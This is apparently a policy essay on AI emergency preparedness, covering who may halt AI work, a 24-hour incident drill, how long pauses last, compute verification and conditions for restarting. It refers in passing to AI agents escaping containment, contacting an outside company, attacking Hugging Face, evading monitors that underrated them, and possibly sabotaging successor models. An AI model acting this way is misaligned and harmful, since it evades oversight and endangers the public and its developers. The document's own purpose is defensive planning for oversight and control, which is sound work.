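China has gone further than most countries in fitting AI into its general emergency system. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines for generative AI, updated that September, set four levels of severity and follow the four phases of Chinese emergency law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares this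 system with the EU's code of practice and the laws of California and New York, which focus on company safety frameworks and incident-reporting deadlines.

The Chinese approach usefully covers what happens after the report, including recovery. But the guidelines aren't binding, and Zhang and colleagues find that China's AI rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They recommend that China require tests for catastrophic risks and if-then commitments from frontier developers. A country with these requirements and an emergency plan would know what should trigger the plan and what to do next.

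### Who may call a pause

The confusion at OpenAI in September shows why staff need to know in advance who is allowed to stop what. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) sets out these roles for a project in which the US government builds the most advanced AI itself. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should do this, and most of the roles would also suit a private company.

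Either technical staff or leaders could start an emergency pause. A board of technical experts would have binding authority over major steps, such as training a new model or giving a system more permissions. A separate team would estimate the risks, so that the people managing them would not be judging their own work. Staff who disagreed with a decision could object through a dissent channel, with a representative to keep them anonymous, and their disputes would have to be resolved as well as recorded.

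Urgent warnings would travel on a channel modelled on CRITIC, which the US government created in 1959 for intelligence about immediate threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. In the version described in 1979, any official could write a message, but only the National Security Agency could send it on, to all recipients at once. An AI version should probably let engineers send warnings directly, since a single gatekeeper could delay them.

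California's refinery rules are a useful compromise between speed and control. After a 2012 fire at a Chevron refinery, the state required employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. An AI company could go slightly further by letting any engineer on duty halt a research job, where a false alarm does little harm, but allowing only a senior manager to withdraw a public model.

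### A drill for the first 24 hours

Written authority to stop may not be enough to make people do it. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but Perez cites a finding that they do so only about 3% of the time. Practice and publicity can help. In February 2026 a man became trapped on an escalator in a station near Boston, and for more than 20 minutes people passed without pressing the stop button. He later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

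A drill for an AI emergency could begin with an alert that agents built on an unreleased model have contacted an outside company. An earlier version of the model is already in public use, including at hospitals. The exercise should use a harmless test system and start without warning, preferably on a Friday evening, when the June order arrived. Six people need clear roles:

- The duty engineer may halt any research job without permission.
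- The incident lead decides on wider measures and records the time of and reason for each.
- The evidence officer prevents anyone, including automatic systems, from deleting records.
- The customer lead contacts hospitals and other essential users.
- An embedded evaluator watches and can warn the government directly.
- A government duty officer checks the facts, contacts cloud companies and other developers, and passes any legal order to the right person.

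| Time since the alert | Decision | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 minutes | Is the alert clearly false? If not, halt the job. | Staff debate who may stop it, or wait for proof of harm. |
| 30–60 minutes | Has all activity stopped, including programs the agents started? | The dashboard shows a halt, but outside systems still receive requests. |
| 1–4 hours | Where else is this model running, and does the public version share the problem? | Nobody can list every copy and its permissions. |
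| 4–12 hours | Should the company limit public access, and which users need a fallback first? | Hospitals learn of the change when their software fails, or the fallback cannot handle the load. |
| 12–24 hours | Should the stop continue, widen or narrow, and does the government need to issue an order? | Officials cannot confirm the company's account, or nobody has set the time of the next review. |

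The evidence officer should save the exact version of the model and its settings, the agents' actions and written reasoning, network records, and a list of the accounts and keys the agents could use. The file should include all alerts, even those the monitors rated as minor, because OpenAI's monitors underrated some cases similar to the September escape. It should also include staff messages, which show who knew what and when. The copies should be in storage the model cannot reach, and the embedded evaluator should hold a second set.

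Organisers of drills should measure the time from the first suspicious action until all related activity ends. Otherwise, a company could report a short halt time that leaves out hours of indecision. Some drills should turn out to be false alarms. If the duty engineer gets into trouble for stopping a harmless job, colleagues will hesitate in the next emergency. In other drills, the usual halt mechanism should fail, so that staff have to contact the data-centre company and find out whether anyone there will answer and accept the order.

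## Holding a pause and ending it

A drill covers the first 24 hours of a stop, but a model can still be dangerous months later. A stop that lasts that long becomes a pause, and someone has to keep it in force and decide when work may resume.

### What a pause buys and what erodes it

The value of a pause depends on the work people do during it, such as repairing safeguards, protecting the weights or finding out why a model misbehaved. Amodei thinks the pauses proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers would have learned little about dangerous models from studying them. Today's models are far more useful to study. He believes one or two extra years of alignment research, which tries to make models behave as their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk.

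When a developer pauses, rivals who keep working reduce its lead. Suppose a developer is eight weeks ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for six. If the rival continues at the same speed, the lead shrinks to two weeks. If the developer finished a dangerous model three weeks before the pause and kept it from the public, the rival will have a similar one by the fifth week of the pause and may release it. If the rival doubles its speed, it will close the original gap in four weeks and be ahead before the pause ends.

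Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls this kind of pause "burning a lead". A cautious company can do it without anyone else's agreement, but its lead limits how long the pause can last.

Even if every large developer observed a ban on large training runs, people could still erode the pause by looking for better algorithms on a few chips. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, a group with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in about 27 months (8 × log₂10), and a group with a hundredth in about four and a half years. If the computing power needed halved every 4.5 months, the faster rate used earlier, they would need only 15 and 30 months. Progress would probably slow if most researchers stopped, though automated research could speed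 it up again.

Chips can also pile up during a pause. Suppose companies double their stock of chips every year during a two-year halt to large training runs, while algorithms become twice as efficient every eight months. By the end, companies have four times the chips and algorithms that are eight times as efficient, so their next run could use 32 times as much effective compute as their last. Without the halt, they might have reached the same level through several intermediate models, each of which would have given people a chance to notice new dangers. Researchers call this build-up an overhang. Limiting the size of the first runs after a pause would reduce the problem, and companies will resist the limit less if they accept it before the pause begins.

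### The attempts of 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Two days later it had 1,293 signatories, according to Notebookcheck. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

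The statement did not call for an immediate slowdown. Nolan explains that the companies want a neutral party that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules, since none thinks it can slow down alone.

Amodei asked for a slowdown on September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the entire internet. His plan called for embedded evaluators, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then agreements with authoritarian governments. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not propose halting training.

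The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the call, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. President Trump rejected it the next day. He said that guardrails were possible but that the US had to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins", as The Business Times' *‘Whoever wins AI wins’* reports. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global AI governance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. So the two governments whose agreement mattered most opposed the plan, although the White House took steps that month towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

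David Sacks told the companies that they could slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frightened them. Anthropic did so on a small scale. On November 30, Amodei announced that it had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times reports that the company will extend the delay if its progress on safety and security falls short. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to this work and was moving more than 100 others. It also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

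Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its work is good enough to restart. METR's embedded staff could probably confirm the dates, but they have no say in when the delay ends.

### Why six weeks became two or three days

Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. The group uses a model that simulates the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and compares when AI reaches certain milestones with and without a delay. The results vary widely with the assumptions, so Lifland gives medians.

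The effect is small because Anthropic delayed a training run, not its research. As an invented example, suppose the current model lets researchers work at 2 times their normal speed, and the next one would raise this to 2.1. If the next model arrives six weeks late, researchers do 84 days' worth of normal work in those 42 days instead of about 88. At the new speed, they make up the four-day shortfall in two days. A long delay to one model can therefore have little effect on the models after it. Lifland thinks the group's estimate is slightly too low.

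A wait before each new model can help with research has a larger effect because it applies again and again:

| Measure | Median delay in the model |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |

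The last row generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. This broadly agrees with Lifland but is not independent confirmation, because they used the same group's model. They also point out that even the 60-day wait falls far short of the extra year or two Amodei hopes for.

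These estimates measure only how much later dangerous AI would arrive, not what Anthropic achieved in the meantime. If better security prevents a theft of the weights, the six weeks could be worth far more than three days. But a company could also have moved staff to security without delaying a model, so only part of that benefit is due to the delay.

### Building the brakes before anyone needs them

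Carlsmith argues that governments and companies should build the ability to restrain AI development before they know whether they will need it. Making each generation of AI safe takes time. If researchers discover they need another two years and nobody can slow development, the only option left is to go ahead and hope the AI is safe. As with if-then commitments, people who doubt the danger can still support the preparations.

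Building brakes may be of little use if rivals will never agree to use them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks the incentives may be less bleak and gives an example with two countries, in which the chance of human extinction is 50% if yours builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both go slowly.

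When the rival is rushing, you have a reason to rush too, since a 50% risk is better than a 60% risk. But when the rival goes slowly, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning the race may not be worth that. Each country therefore wants to do what the other does, so a credible promise to go slowly can be enough to change the outcome. This reasoning fails if one government thinks the danger is imaginary, as Trump apparently does, because that government would rush either way.

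The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, also wants to prepare, though it is unsure whether a slowdown would do more good than harm. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues look for measures that would be cheap or useful even if the danger proved small. If automated research crossed a threshold for severe risk, they would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety and to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

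Others think the time for preparation is over. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, called in November for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

Even if everyone observes a pause, it delays benefits such as cures for diseases. About 0.75% of people die each year. Carlsmith calculates that even if safe superintelligence could prevent all these deaths, a year's delay would be worthwhile for people alive today if it lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of a pause would easily meet this threshold, but later years might not, because researchers would already have made the easiest safety gains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a similar calculation but accepts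 a delay of a few years at most.

The calculation probably overstates the harm of a pause, since no technology is likely to end all deaths at once. A pause would also leave existing AI in use. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that current models could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped.

The objection about China is stronger when only one country pauses. Amodei puts China six to 12 months behind the US, so a longer American pause could use up the whole lead. He would protect the lead with tighter export controls on chips and better defences against theft. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that an American pause would slow China too, because the models Chinese companies could steal or learn from would be less advanced. Both points make a pause of several months easier to defend. But Lifland believes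 making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the lead, so a pause of that length would probably need China's agreement.

Carlsmith worries most that an effective pause could concentrate too much power. A national regulator can restrict AI without building it, just as the US aviation authority certifies aircraft without making them. No such neutral authority exists between countries, so governments might merge their AI projects into one or let the strongest country enforce the rules. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several bodies and giving their powers an expiry date. These safeguards would help, though a single country with overwhelming military power could ignore them.

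### Checking that everyone has paused

Countries that distrust each other will not pause for long unless they can check compliance. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement in which the US and China would lead a coalition to limit large training runs and dangerous research. Verification is central to the agreement, and inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips exist, where they are and what they are used for.

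Counting chips is the easiest of these tasks, because a handful of companies, such as the chipmaker TSMC and its equipment supplier ASML, dominate the supply chain. Inspectors can compare production and sales records with the chips they find. But if they can account for only 95% of two million chips, 100,000 are missing. At the speed assumed earlier for the European threshold, those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month, enough to reach California's threshold for a frontier model.

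The missing chips would still need a building and electricity. If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, 100,000 of them would need 150 megawatts, as much as a small power station produces. Inspectors can therefore look for large, unexplained users of electricity. A cheater could spread the chips over many small sites, but training across distant sites is harder.

Finding out what a declared data centre is doing is harder, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. One clue is that a large training run makes thousands of chips exchange data constantly, whereas a small group of chips can answer a question. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips, or have the hardware produce a signed record of its work. They would have to do this without learning company or state secrets.

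For a short pause within the US, the AI Futures Project proposes a simpler rule that companies must use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Auditors would not have to separate safe research from dangerous research, because both would stop. The rule still has gaps, because a company could generate training data before the pause and save it for later, and its staff could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

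| What inspectors check | What they could use now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Production records and site visits | A reliable account of chips already sold or smuggled |
| Data centres | Electricity use, satellite images and visits | A way to find many small sites |
| Workloads inside one country | Embedded auditors with access to company logs | Legal authority and enough auditors |
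| Workloads in a rival country | Little that both sides would trust | Tested devices that confirm the work without revealing secrets |
| Research on algorithms | Whistleblowers and interviews | Any method that is both reliable and tolerable |

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could make American companies slow down today with little preparation. Verification between rival countries is much less advanced, and Fist and colleagues want the US to develop the technology for it faster.

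Research on algorithms may never be easy to check. Carlsmith warns that the surveillance needed to rule out secret projects would be frightening. He recalls that the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years despite a treaty, because the treaty had no effective verification. A more realistic agreement would assume that some research continues, and would lower its compute limits as algorithms improve. On that basis, Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could hold a pause for at least a few years.

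### Deciding when to restart

Whoever orders a pause should say beforehand what would end it. Otherwise companies do not know what to work on, and either side can change its demands once the pause becomes inconvenient. The June order against Fable 5 had no conditions for ending it.

Some proposals set conditions that nobody could test. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, which had over 50,000 signatories according to the AI Safety Newsletter, calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be developed safely and "strong public buy-in". The wording appears in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, and it does not explain who would decide that scientists agree or how much public support is enough. More practical conditions for a pause might be:

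- Outside testers who know how the repair works have failed to get round it for a month.
- Monitors catch an agreed share of planted misbehaviour, and the halt mechanism works in a surprise drill.
- A hired team of hackers has failed to copy the weights.
- The developer has a plan for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected.

Carlsmith warns against demanding a formal proof of safety, because each extra year of waiting has drawbacks and dangers of its own. He prefers a system like a responsible scaling policy, with a new decision at each level of capability, to a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged.

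The developer should not certify its own work. Within one country, a regulator could read the company's full safety argument without revealing its secrets to competitors. The AI Futures Project would have several independent assessors estimate a company's risk, then use a weighted average. This would make it harder for a company to benefit from one lenient assessor, though all the assessors would still face pressure from the industry.

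To judge whether an American model is safe, an international certifier may need to see the methods behind it, and the US would fear that the certifier's Chinese staff would pass them on. China would have the same worry about American staff. Each country could instead certify its own developers while foreign inspectors checked only the amount of computing power. Neither country would then have to reveal its algorithms, but each would have to trust the other's safety judgements.

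Restarting in steps reduces the damage from a mistaken certificate. Developers could first resume safety research on existing models, then training runs no larger than those before the pause, and only later larger ones. In the earlier example, the pause left room for a 32-fold increase in effective compute. A limit that doubled after each successful check would allow the full increase in five steps.

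A plan from the AI Futures Project could serve as the middle stage. Companies would use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. They would have to publish most of the code and results of the safety research, so a company that used the safety share to improve its models would also help its rivals. Another option is to let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. A newly trained model would then have less opportunity to sabotage its successor.

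Developers may never meet the conditions for ending the pause, and officials cannot wait indefinitely because small-scale research makes the forbidden abilities cheaper to develop every year. The order that starts the pause should set a date, perhaps 18 months later, by which the legislature must decide what to do next. It could pass a lasting ban, allow only narrower systems that cannot act on their own, or accept a slow restart and say publicly what risk remains. Carlsmith would allow standards to change if unapproved projects were about to catch up. That exception is reasonable, but an outside body should confirm that the projects are that close, since every paused company will have an interest in believing it.

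### An open-ended halt or one that lapses

An open-ended halt protects the public if officials are slow or divided, but it can outlast the danger or, like the June order, give officials a bargaining tool. A halt that lapses unless officials renew it avoids these problems, but opponents can end it by blocking a single renewal. If officials issue 90-day orders like those in the FRONTIER Act, a two-year halt needs seven renewals. Even if each renewal has a 90% chance of approval, the halt has only a 48% chance of lasting that long (0.9⁷). Companies that expect the halt to lapse may also spend the time buying chips instead of improving their safeguards.

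If the developer cannot repair the danger, the full halt could expire unless renewed. Developers could then resume training at the old size but would need a certificate to exceed it.
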